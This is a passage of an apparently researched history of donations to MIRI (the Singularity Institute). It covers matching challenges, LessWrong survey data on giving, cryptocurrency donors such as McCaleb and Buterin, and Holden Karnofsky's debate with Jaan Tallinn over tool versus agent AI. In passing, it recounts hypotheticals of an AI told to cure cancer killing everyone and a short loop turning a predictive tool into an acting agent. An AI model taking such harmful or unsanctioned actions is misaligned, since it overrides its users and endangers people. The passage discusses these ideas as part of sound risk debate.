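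The backers might have paid the matching money anyway, for two reasons. Other readers might have filled the challenge without this gift, so the backers would still have owed the full $125,000. And if the challenge had fallen short, the backers might still have given the institute some of the unclaimed money later. If *g* is the reader's gift, *s* is the chance that the challenge would otherwise fall short, and *k* is the share of unclaimed matching money that the backers would really have kept, then the gift brings the institute about *g*(1 + *sk*) in extra money. If *s* is a quarter and *k* is a half, a $500 gift is worth $562.50 to the institute rather than $1,000.

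These values are only illustrative, but *k* was probably low for the regular backers. Evans had been giving since 2004 and helped back at least three challenges in less than two years, which suggests that he would have kept supporting the institute even if strangers hadn't joined in. A reader of the 2011 appeal made the same point about its backers when he asked whether they had signed an agreement to spend any unclaimed money on "a giant party" and, if not, why they wouldn't just donate it when the challenge ended.

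Another reader then made that kind of promise. He had $1,100 to spare and said he would donate the same fraction of it as the institute raised of its target. If the challenge reached only 80 per cent, he would give $880 and spend the other $220 on a party he would not otherwise have held. His employer, Microsoft, would match whatever he gave. He admitted the plan was not binding, but it was more explicit than anything the institute had announced about its main backers.

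In December 2010 a reader objected that donation matching was close to blackmail, because people with money to spare would withhold it unless others met their demands by a deadline. A commenter replied with an example of two donors who would each rather keep a dollar for luxuries than see the institute get one dollar, but would each give up the dollar if the institute got two. Neither will give alone, but a match lets them agree to give together, which both prefer, without either coercing the other.

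This answers the charge of blackmail well, but it assumes that both donors would otherwise keep their money. That assumption fits an undecided new donor better than it fits Evans. It fits very well with one exchange in the same thread, in which a reader who had never given a significant amount offered $500 if somebody else would give twice as much. Someone gave $1,000, and the first reader paid.

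Some of the smaller gifts were also money that readers would have given anyway. One reader had made his annual donation a few days before the challenge opened and promised to bring forward his gift for 2011 so that it would count. Another made a New Year's resolution to check for an upcoming matching drive before giving to anything. Others gave more than usual, including one who added $2,000 to his typical annual donation in 2011. The challenges probably raised some extra money from readers and concentrated their ordinary giving into a few weeks.

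The institute had a stronger argument for small gifts, based on American tax law. A public charity has to show that enough of its money comes from the public, and any part of a donor's giving above 2 per cent of the charity's total over several years does not count as public support. In 2011 a reader quoted the institute's explanation that the public share had to be at least 10 per cent and preferably a third.

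If a charity receives $400,000 from each of four large donors and another $400,000 from small donors over the period, only $40,000 from each large donor counts as public support, or $160,000 in all. Together with the small gifts, that makes $560,000, or 28 per cent of the $2 million total. Without the small donors, the public share would be only 8 per cent of $1.6 million. The institute said in 2011 that it was running short of public support, so gifts from readers were useful even if they attracted no matching money. They allowed the institute to keep accepting large gifts from people like Thiel and Tallinn.

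### Readers who refused

LessWrong users were practised at finding faults in arguments, and there was plenty to criticise in the institute's appeals. In December 2010, one critic asked how likely it was that the world's most effective charity happened to be the one connected with the blog they were reading. He thought readers had picked the cause that came most easily to mind, the kind of error the site warned against.

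His opponents replied that the same objection would rule out any action, since nobody can be sure of doing the best possible thing. They added that several very intelligent people had studied the question and decided to devote their lives to it. Another user approved of the rest of that reply but pointed out that intelligent people also defend creationism, including a chess master and published chemist. He thought the support of clever people was a reason to look at a claim but not strong evidence for it.

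The critic's argument deserved a better reception. He received many downvotes, partly for his sneering tone, and one reader found it disheartening that a community of "rationalists" was so quick to silence dissent. The replies gave no evidence that anyone had compared the institute with other charities before giving. But the critic's conclusion was too strong, because people who already think AI is the greatest danger have far fewer charities to compare. In 2010, very few besides the institute were working on it.

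A more cautious reader neither gave nor condemned those who did. He respected the people at the institute but judged from its output so far that its approach was probably not useful for building a safe AI, except by making more people aware of the problem. He planned to keep his money invested until he knew more. Like Karnofsky, he accepted much of the argument but doubted the institute.

Some disputes were about numbers too small or too large to judge by intuition. A presentation discussed under the 2011 appeal estimated that each dollar given would save eight lives. With a world population of about seven billion, one reader calculated, that meant each dollar had roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction. At that rate, doubling the institute's budget of about $500,000 for a year would have a one-in-2,000 chance of preventing it. He said this did not sound obviously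 crazy, but it was more than he would grant a charity merely because it claimed to be reducing the risk. Another reader thought the eight-lives figure would only put people off, because anyone who wasn't already convinced would find it absurd.

One donor thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the institute would fail and that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and said he was giving in the hope of reducing that chance.

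In 2011 a reader challenged the institute's claim that a rationality training camp had been "wildly successful". He had seen no evidence beyond the institute's own blog and a few participants' impressions, and he asked whether anyone there would admit it if the camp had failed. Another reader objected that phrases like "Donate now" were manipulative, but donated anyway. Probably few charities had to defend such ordinary fundraising language to their own supporters.

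### Evans, Merritt, Schwall and Blume

Some supporters gave hundreds of thousands of dollars without becoming well known outside the community. MIRI credits Loren Merritt with $750,000, Edwin Evans with $639,196, Richard Schwall with $573,730 and Michael Blume with $139,655. Together that is about $2.1 million, more than either Tallinn or the Thiel Foundation gave directly. The comparison is rough because these totals include matching funds, so a dollar Evans gave to match one from Blume could be counted under both names.

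Evans is the earliest of them. He gave in 2004, more than two years before Overcoming Bias opened, so the blogs can't be why he started. He may have subscribed to Yudkowsky's mailing list, SL4, but he could equally have met someone from the institute. The blogs may have helped keep him interested, since he was still giving more than a decade after Yudkowsky finished the Sequences.

Schwall and Blume both helped back the 2011 summer challenge, under the names Rick Schwall and Mike Blume. By then the Sequences had been complete for over two years, and both men were giving to an institute that raised much of its money on LessWrong. They are more likely than Evans to have come through the blog, but the dates show only that they could have read it before giving. Merritt, whose total was the largest of the four, has the route that is hardest to trace, because Merritt was not among the named backers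 of either 2010 challenge or the 2011 summer challenge.

Scott Siskind gave less, but he has described how he came to give. He wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, ran its annual surveys and later became well known as the blogger Scott Alexander. Gwern Branwen's *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014* quotes him as saying that he had once written a great deal about effective altruism, excitedly, while giving nothing. He began donating a tenth of his salary, about $5,000 a year, when he got a paid post as a junior doctor. MIRI lists his total as $45,500. He was engaged with the ideas for years before he had money to give, so the delay between his reading and his giving doesn't suggest that the reading had little effect.

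### What readers reported giving

The site's surveys cover many more people than these few histories. In 2013, 1,636 people responded, and 1,191 of them said how much they had given in the past year to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality, a related charity that teaches reasoning. They gave an average of $307, but at least three-quarters gave nothing, so a small minority supplied all the money. The following year, 1,503 people responded, and the 1,011 who answered this question reported giving an average of $512. Again, at least three-quarters reported no gift.

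These averages imply totals of about $366,000 in 2013 and $517,000 in 2014, which are large sums for two small charities. Respondents gave only about $7,000 in total to other organisations working on existential risk in 2013, so nearly all the money they gave to reduce such risks went to the institute that ran the site or to its neighbour.

Most readers were less convinced than the donors. In 2013, 56 per cent said they had read at least half of the Sequences, but only 14 per cent chose unfriendly AI as the most likely global catastrophe. More chose an engineered pandemic or environmental collapse. In 2014 they rated MIRI's mission at 3.9 out of 5 on average and its effectiveness at 3.2. Reading Yudkowsky at length evidently did not turn most people into donors, or even persuade them that AI was the greatest danger.

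Identifying as an effective altruist was a better predictor of who gave. Among the 2013 respondents who reported their giving, the 412 who called themselves effective altruists gave an average of $800 to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality, compared with $53 for the other 853, so they supplied nearly nine-tenths of the money. Some may have read Yudkowsky before joining the movement, while others may already have been in the habit of giving when they came to LessWrong. The survey had no question about which came first.

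Four-fifths of survey respondents in 2013 said they had no in-person contact with the LessWrong community, so a large audience knew Yudkowsky's ideas only online. The donors could still have come mainly from the other fifth.

Critics of the institute suspected that some readers gave out of fear. They pointed to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from a 2010 LessWrong post, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help to build it. In the 2016 survey, which drew 3,083 responses from LessWrong and related blogs, about 5 per cent of those who gave an opinion on the argument thought it was correct. They were twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI, but their gifts came to $6,601, about 5 per cent of the total. People who worry about the basilisk are probably already worried about AI, which would explain the higher rate of giving even if fear of the basilisk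 did not motivate it.

All these figures depend on who chose to answer and whether they told the truth. Nobody checked the reported gifts, and a single invented donation of $50,000 would have added $42 to the 2013 average. In a discussion of *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, a critic compared such surveys to a study of Christians in Oxford that had mostly reached Catholics. A blog's keener readers are probably more likely both to fill in a long questionnaire and to donate, so the share of LessWrong's audience who donated was probably even smaller than in the surveys.

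Branwen combined the 2013 and 2014 survey answers, excluding 2014 respondents who had taken an earlier survey. Among the 1,599 people who reported their giving to charities of all kinds, the median was $50 a year and the largest gift was $110,000. Older respondents gave more even at the same income, and his model implies that someone ten years older gave roughly twice as much. Young people who read Yudkowsky in 2013 might therefore have given the institute far more later, as Siskind did once he had a salary.

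## Cryptocurrency donors: Jed McCaleb, Vitalik Buterin and anonymous investors

From 2013, most of MIRI's largest gifts from individuals came from people who had made money in cryptocurrency. Five of them gave more than $500,000 at a time. Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin gave under their own names. The other three, who are anonymous, gave nearly four-fifths of the money. Neither McCaleb nor Buterin seems to have said publicly that Yudkowsky's writing brought him to AI risk, though Buterin was using ideas from Yudkowsky's circle well before his first large gift.

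| When | Donor | Gift | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter of 2013–14 | Jed McCaleb | XRP | about $525,000 |
| May 2017 | Anonymous, outside the US | Ether | $1.01 million |
| December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $763,970 |
| By June 2018 | Anonymous, in Canada | Not stated | $1.02 million |
| 2021 | Anonymous, an earlier donor | 3,001 MKR tokens | $15,592,829 when sold |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | 1,050 ether | $4,378,159 |
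| Early 2026 | Anonymous | Not stated | $2.9 million |

### Jed McCaleb

Like Tallinn, McCaleb was a programmer who had worked on file sharing. He created the eDonkey network, then turned a site for trading *Magic: The Gathering* cards into Mt. Gox, the first exchange between bitcoin and dollars. He sold it in 2011 and later created Ripple, a payment network whose currency is XRP.

In late 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, decided to accept XRP as well as bitcoin and asked McCaleb for advice. McCaleb answered that he had been thinking of giving some himself. In CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, Muehlhauser says he had not known that McCaleb was "a fan of MIRI's research".

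The gift was worth $525,000 at the exchange rate of the time, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), which made it the institute's largest donation until then. Over the same twelve months, MIRI received $250,000 from Thiel and $100,000 from Tallinn. The institute planned to use McCaleb's money to begin hiring a full-time Friendly AI research team. It could not spend that much XRP at once, so it converted some and kept some as an investment. In a notice about investing in XRP, MIRI (2014) also offered to sell some to "members of our community". The $525,000 is therefore a valuation, and the institute may have received a different amount in the end. MIRI now credits McCaleb with $773,137 in all.

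Muehlhauser's surprise is the best evidence that McCaleb came to the institute by reading, since McCaleb had evidently followed its work without its director knowing. The evidence is not strong, because by 2013 several people were writing MIRI's papers, and Muehlhauser already knew McCaleb well enough to ask him for advice.

No record shows whether McCaleb read Yudkowsky before he first gave to MIRI. In *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters*, a guest post for the institute's winter fundraiser in 2015, he wrote that human-level AI would arrive sooner than people imagined and that MIRI's independence from profit made its research safer and more neutral. He did not mention Yudkowsky, LessWrong or how he had found the subject. He cited an open letter by scientists, but they had signed it only a few months earlier, too late to have prompted his first gift. CoinDesk had described him in 2014 as known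 for an interest in AI and the Singularity, so he may have held these views before he read anything by the institute.

### What Buterin had read by 2016

Buterin invented Ethereum, a network that records payments and runs programs, and its success had probably made him a billionaire by age 23. His reading is better documented than McCaleb's because he published an essay about AI risk seventeen months before his first large gift to MIRI.

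In *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, Buterin (2016) argued that both fields face the problem of controlling something very clever with something simple that is hard to change afterwards. People working on AI safety want to constrain machines far more intelligent than themselves, while cryptocurrency designers write short, fixed rules that have to withstand scheming humans. His example from AI was a machine told to cure cancer, which might decide that the most reliable method was to kill everyone first.

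Several of Buterin's ideas were familiar to Yudkowsky's readers. He referred to the "complexity of value problem", the subject of Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". He discussed agents that cooperate because they can read each other's source code, a problem MIRI's researchers also worked on. He also borrowed the "values handshake", in which two agents agree to pursue the average of their goals, from a short story by Scott Alexander (Scott Siskind), a former LessWrong writer. Buterin had therefore read at least one writer from LessWrong by July 2016.

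The essay doesn't show that Buterin read Yudkowsky's blog before he met any of its readers. He thanked Tallinn for comments on a draft, so by then he knew a donor who had become interested in AI risk through the blog. He may have picked up the vocabulary from Tallinn, or met Tallinn because he already used it. The blog probably had some influence on him either way, but only second-hand if he met Tallinn first.

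Later evidence is weaker. The notes to the interview *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) list LessWrong, Siskind's blog Slate Star Codex and MIRI's website among the things discussed, but Buterin had by then been a donor for more than a year. An Effective Altruism Forum user commented on *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell* that Buterin had previously been active on LessWrong, but gave no date or link.

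Unlike Tallinn, Buterin has apparently not described being persuaded by an essay. He also had other ways to encounter the argument. According to The Portal Wiki's *The Ethereal Prince and His Virtual Machine* (2019), he had been a Thiel Fellow, paid by Thiel's foundation to work on his own projects instead of attending college. Thiel was still donating to MIRI at about that time. Buterin has probably read writing from the community Yudkowsky founded, but it is uncertain whether that reading led to his gifts.

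Buterin's gift of ether was the largest donation to MIRI's December 2017 fundraiser, which raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). The institute's annual review lists his gift as $1,000 larger, probably by mistake. In 2021 he sent MIRI 1,050 ether without warning. Including smaller gifts, his total on MIRI's donor list is $5,411,216, more than three times Tallinn's.

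### The Shiba Inu coins

Buterin's largest contribution to work on AI risk went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn had co-founded, and its size was mostly accidental. In 2021, during a craze for joke currencies, the developers of one called Shiba Inu sent him an enormous quantity of their tokens without being asked. He sold some for ether and gave the rest away, half to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid-19 emergency, and half to FLI.

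At market prices the tokens were worth billions of dollars. One commenter on the GiveWell thread valued those Buterin still held at $9 billion, which was the latest sale price multiplied by the number of tokens. A large sale would push that price down. In a post of 13 March 2026, quoted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin wrote that he had expected the sale to bring "at most $10–25M" because he thought the market was too thin to absorb more. Instead, he wrote, "they managed to cash out something like $500M".

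"They" probably means FLI alone, since the post was about Buterin's relations with FLI. If so, FLI received 20 to 50 times what Buterin thought he was giving, and over 90 times his total for MIRI. The figure is a round number that Buterin himself stated five years after the event.

Buterin thus meant to make a gift that was large but ordinary for a man of his wealth, using tokens he had never wanted, so it is poor evidence of how strongly he felt about AI risk. In the same statement, he set out his differences with FLI over that risk, according to MEXC's *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026). Yudkowsky's blog may have contributed to FLI's half-billion dollars through Buterin's acquaintance with Tallinn, but nobody seems to have documented that Tallinn asked for the money or suggested the charity.

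### Three anonymous investors

MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) announced a "surprise" gift of $1.01 million from an Ethereum investor, which had arrived on 30 May. The gift alone raised the foreign share of the year's contributions from 25 to 42 per cent, so the donor must have lived outside the United States. The following year MIRI (2018) thanked "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", in Canada, for $1.02 million. This gift came through RC Forward, which lets Canadians give to foreign charities with a tax advantage. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 06/2018* (2018) reported that the gift had gone through by June.

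One of these two people donated again in 2021, giving 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of MakerDAO, a project that issues a currency meant to hold a steady value. MIRI's pages differ on which of the two it was. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* identified the donor as the 2017 investor. The November 2024 version of *Transparency and Financials* instead credited "an anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2018 and 2021" and listed "a different" one for 2017.

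The later list is more likely to be right. Separating the two donors had to be deliberate, and MIRI kept the wording in 2026 when it added another investor. In its 2021 announcement, MIRI could easily have confused two anonymous gifts from Ethereum investors, made a year apart and differing by only $10,000. But MIRI was in touch with the donor when it made that announcement, so some doubt remains. Either way, the donor's total is about $16.6 million, which is ten times what MIRI credits to Tallinn personally and slightly more than it credits to Open Philanthropy, the large foundation-backed grantmaker.

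The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the 2021 gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. The annual limit was two-thirds of what MIRI had spent in 2018, $3.75 million. The limit may help explain why MIRI held no public fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025.

The donor gave this money when there was little published work to judge. MIRI had begun keeping its research private by default, and in 2020 it said that its main research effort had "largely failed", according to Longterm Wiki. Someone who gives $15.6 million at such a time probably trusts the staff or is firmly convinced of the danger. The donor could have come to either view by reading the Sequences, or through friendship with the staff without ever reading them.

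A third investor approached the institute in January 2026 and offered $2.9 million to complete its fundraising goal, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That notice doesn't mention cryptocurrency, but the amount fits where MIRI's list places the "different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2026". Yudkowsky had hoped readers would approach MIRI themselves, as this investor did, though by 2026 a stranger could also have heard of MIRI from its book or the news.

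Without names, no one can check what any of the three had read, whom they knew, whether an essay changed their minds or how long they waited to give. It is therefore unknown whether the largest gift MIRI has had from an individual came from a reader.

### Early holders or the newly rich

Two things could explain why so much cryptocurrency went to MIRI, a small charity. LessWrong's readers may have been unusually likely to buy it early, in which case some of MIRI's existing supporters became rich. Or people who had suddenly become rich from cryptocurrency may have looked for unusual causes to fund and found MIRI.

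The two groups overlapped. Hal Finney, who advised Yudkowsky on fundraising in 2002, received the first bitcoin payment in 2009. MIRI was accepting bitcoin by 2013. The LessWrong post *MIRI 2014 Summer Matching Challenge and one-off opportunity to donate for free* (2014) explained how to claim free units of Stellar, McCaleb's next currency, and donate them to MIRI. Some readers refused because claiming them required a Facebook account.

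The closest thing to a count of these donors comes from a 2018 contest in which charities competed for matching money by attracting gifts in ether. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports that the institute won with 64 qualifying donations, against 22 for the runner-up, the Lupus Foundation. MIRI had 637 donors that year, so perhaps a tenth of them gave ether. That is a high proportion for any charity, although the contest's complicated matching formula also appealed to MIRI's supporters, some of whom tried to figure out exactly how it worked.

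Small holders supplied little of the money. In 2017 at least nine-tenths of MIRI's cryptocurrency came from the $1.01 million gift and from Buterin, Christian Calderon and a group of professional poker players. This pattern fits either a community of early buyers, a few of whom would have made far more than the rest, or a handful of rich outsiders.

Cryptocurrency prices peaked in December 2017. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), cryptocurrency made up about 42 per cent of contributions to MIRI that year and 23 per cent the next. Rising prices would prompt a long-standing reader to give, but they would also create new millionaires with no previous interest in AI, so the timing doesn't show whether the donors were already readers.

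Cryptocurrency donors also gave to causes other than AI risk. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 09/2018* (2018) reports that in 2018 another cryptocurrency donor sent nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars to the Against Malaria Foundation through RC Forward. This was more than the Canadian gift to MIRI. Buterin gave $54 million to GiveWell, which recommends charities working in poor countries. The links accompanying *Vitalik on science, his philanthropy and effective altruism*, an interview with him, include groups working on ageing and pandemic prevention. Malaria nets are not an unusual cause, so an interest in unusual causes explains only part of this giving.

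Buterin was writing about AI safety in mid-2016, before the boom that made his fortune, which also counts against sudden wealth as the main explanation for his giving. The boom does explain how he could give $763,970 the following year. There is no similar record of earlier interest for McCaleb or the anonymous donors.

Effective altruism may explain more of the gifts than either theory, because its organisations actively sought cryptocurrency donors and made it easy for them to give. RC Forward handled the Canadian donation, and the poker players gave through Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that recruits donors in their profession. When Buterin gave to GiveWell in 2021, a commenter said that several people from LessWrong and effective altruist investing groups had tried to reach him beforehand, but wasn't sure they had influenced him. According to Longterm Wiki, cryptocurrency money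 also made up part of the $7.7 million that MIRI counts as Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, with $1.46 million coming from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

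## Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk: larger sums by other routes

Holden Karnofsky read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but in 2012 he advised donors not to give to Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky then ran, began to fund MIRI, and it is now the largest donor on MIRI's public list. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research to a different charity, far more than any LessWrong reader had given by then. Yudkowsky's writing had not persuaded Karnofsky, and it probably reached Musk mainly through other people.

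### A reader who was not persuaded

In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that several people had asked for his opinion of the institute. He said that all he knew of the subject came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and talking with Michael Vassar, the institute's president. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed the matter off. But he did not think a gift to the institute would do much good.

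In the comments he said he would pay to avert even a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, if he had high confidence in the numbers. But he had no numbers for the institute, only a sense that success was very unlikely and that the stakes would be huge. He thought it would be foolish to give on that basis, and called it "Pascal's mugging", a term from Yudkowsky's circle for handing over your money because someone promises a huge but far-fetched reward.

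Nick Beckstead, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, replied that a vague probability can still have a lower bound. For example, a person may be unable to say how likely a disaster is but still be sure that the chance is above one in a thousand. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any particular threshold.

He had known people in this circle for longer than the blog post suggests. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he wrote that he was introduced to it in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He recalled that several people told him about Yudkowsky's views on AI at that time. His early contacts included Vassar and the researcher Carl Shulman. He also enjoyed Overcoming Bias, but he did not say whether he read it before he met them. He had certainly read Yudkowsky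 before he knew him, since he wrote in May 2012 that the two had never interacted.

When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, they named Thiel and Tallinn as their most impressive supporters. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn, and said talking to him might help change his own mind.

### The exchange with Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then exchanged emails for six weeks. Dario Amodei joined the call on the sceptical side. Ten years later he co-founded Anthropic, with Tallinn as its first lead investor.

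Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful work so early, and compared it to designing Facebook before the internet. He expected people to have specialised AI programs that could redo the institute's research in much less time, long before a machine surpassed people at everything. Tallinn replied that he saw a double-digit percentage chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster. He felt like someone with a terminal disease, for whom even a premature search for a cure is better than doing nothing.

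Amodei thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei said that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what they expected, and that the steps they thought would defuse it might even be the most likely to set it off. Tallinn answered that human intelligence had already transformed the planet, so the burden of proof lay with anyone who said the institute's work could not be useful.

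He was less insistent about money. He wanted the institute to build safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly, and he thought more funding could widen the search for answers. But he said the staff seemed to have "enough funding for what they're doing now". He made this remark between two of the institute's matching challenges, and readers of the notes had good reason to ask what an extra $500 would achieve.

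Most of the emails concern an AI that recommends actions but doesn't take them. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. His program would use a fixed body of data *D* to predict the outcome *f*(*a*, *D*) of each possible action *a*, score each outcome with a function *U* that captured what the user wanted, and display the action with the highest score. An agent would make the same calculation but carry out the action. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software left the action to the user, so he expected advanced AI to do so too.

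Tallinn worried most about the prediction step. He asked what the program would do with a hard question, such as whether another program would ever stop running. It might look for more computing power to find the answer, and he asked what would stop that search from doing harm. Karnofsky saw no such danger in a calculation that copied human prediction on better hardware.

Tallinn's other main objection was that someone could easily turn the tool into an agent by writing a short "master" program that kept asking it for the best action and then performed it. His example was a loop that asked which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected rival groups to compete by cutting the time their machines spent waiting for people.

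Karnofsky agreed that such a loop was probably easy to write, but he didn't expect careful developers to use one. Seven months after Google announced its self-driving car project, he wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

They also disagreed about whether an AI could teach itself. Karnofsky accepted that a program might learn chess by trial and error, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, but he thought no one could simulate the whole world well enough for a program to learn general intelligence that way. He added that even in chess, people had worked out the winning methods. That point no longer held after 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules alone, but the result did not show that the wider world could be simulated well enough.

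By the end, each man thought the other's forecast depended on too many things going a particular way. Tallinn understood Karnofsky to be at least 99 per cent sure that the first general AI would be a reporting tool, that it would have no harmful side effects and that nobody would use it to build something else. This would have been a very strong position, since three independent claims that are each 90 per cent likely have only a 73 per cent chance of all being true. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent.

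Karnofsky said this was not quite his view. He thought it more likely that specialised AI would make the institute's research obsolete, or that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years. He thought the institute's usefulness depended on a long list of questionable assumptions.

The LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011) quotes his conclusion that they disagreed more about philosophy and how people would behave than about computer science. A commenter there made a sharper objection to the reporting tool than Tallinn had, arguing that a machine that chooses its answer by predicting what will happen after it gives that answer is already acting on the world, even if it only prints text.

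Yudkowsky had persuaded Tallinn but not Karnofsky, and neither changed his mind much during the exchange. Tallinn cited Yudkowsky's post "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", which Karnofsky already knew. Karnofsky thought it applied to machines that pursue goals, which his tool would not do.

### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky (2012) published his full case, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on 11 May. He posted it only to LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there.

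He made three main objections to the institute's argument:

- Even a carefully designed "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous. If 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof of its safety, he would still expect a disaster with more than 90 per cent probability, because nobody could test the theory before betting the world on it.
- The institute ignored the difference between tools and agents. By encouraging people to build agents, it was more likely to raise the risk of extinction than to lower it, if it had any effect at all.
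- The institute's scenario was too specific. He thought there was a better than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

His criticisms of the organisation were just as damaging. It published little for its size, and thefts in 2009 had cost it the equivalent of 22 per cent of that year's budget. He also doubted that its famous backers agreed with it. After watching Thiel speak at the Singularity Summit, he suspected that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and might be donating to support the conference. Thiel's later statements suggest that this was a good guess.

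By then Karnofsky had read "the vast majority" of the Sequences, including the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and disagreed with very little in them. But he did not think they showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, any more than good essays about basketball would show that their writer could play. As in 2011, he wanted to see impressive achievements. Tallinn had checked the argument for bugs, as a programmer would, while Karnofsky was evaluating a charity and gave at least as much weight to who was making the argument.

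He advised donors to withhold their money from the institute. Those determined to reduce existential risk could put the money in a donor-advised fund with "existential risk" in its name and wait for better organisations. He thought the incentive this created would help the institute's mission more than a gift would.

### The institute's answer

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, saw a draft and accepted much of it. He said the complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing by the institute. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. In the comments under his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser named three texts as the official answer, totaling 13,940 words.

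In the discussion below *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky did not deny that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but he thought the difference sounded bigger in English than it would be in mathematics. A designer would still have to specify exactly what the program should optimise, and a mistake would have much the same result whether the program was called a tool or an agent.

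Muehlhauser answered the third objection by describing the institute's aim more broadly. It wanted a team of experts who could judge, among other things, which research would still matter as AI developed, so it was not relying entirely on one theory. Karnofsky replied that a broader mission called for a more impressive organisation. A commenter then asked him to describe a group that would meet his standard, and to say how likely one was to appear within ten years if the institute's donors set their money aside. The question was fair, because money in a donor-advised fund would do nothing for the cause unless someone started a better charity.

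The founder and the executive director also disagreed in public about what donations had achieved. Yudkowsky said the institute's recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser doubted it, because many of the changes had cost very little. When he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

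Yudkowsky then said that he had never been able to run the organisation, and that donors had kept it alive until it found someone who could. If he was right, early donors funded the charity for several years before it was competently run.

The critique did not drive away the main donors. Thiel and Tallinn both gave again in 2013.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Between 2012 and 2015 Karnofsky changed his explanation of why so few experts supported the institute. He had assumed that an important subject would have experts, and that their silence meant they had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. His best guess was that they had something like the tool argument in mind, but he later wrote in the Open Philanthropy document that this guess was wrong.

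He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked on AI. He found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. In January 2014 he began a preliminary investigation of the subject.

That month he also discussed existential risk with the institute's two leading figures (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). In 2016 he said that a conversation from about that time, probably this one, had shown him that the institute's key staff thought their scenarios had a substantial chance of happening, sometimes at least 10 per cent, and were not relying on tiny probabilities.

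Karnofsky said his "most dramatic update" came from the reception of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was "very similar to" the arguments MIRI had been making without much success, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the researchers he followed used his distinction between tools and agents.

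FLI's conference in January 2015 was "another major update" for Karnofsky. He sent representatives, and their reports convinced him that the strong hidden objections did not exist. Progress in machine learning also weakened his own argument, because reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding successful actions, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools.

Karnofsky had therefore known the argument for about seven years before he accepted it. The book that changed his mind contained little he had not already heard, but in 2014 and 2015 he learned how informed people reacted to it. This fits his 2012 demand for endorsements and achievements, and explains why more of Yudkowsky's essays would probably not have persuaded him.

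He still gave generous credit to the people he had met from 2007 onward, whose writings he associated mainly with Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. He had once thought they had "a strange obsession", but now saw "genuine early insight and impact", and he thought they had "played a major role" in getting others to take AI risk seriously. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. He singled out Shulman's reasoning for praise, but did not credit any specific essay by Yudkowsky.

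By then, Karnofsky lived and worked with Beckstead, who had close ties to this community. Karnofsky admitted that his changing social circle had played a part in his change of views, though a relatively minor one. He summarized his new views in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on 6 September 2016.

### Moskovitz, Tuna and the grants

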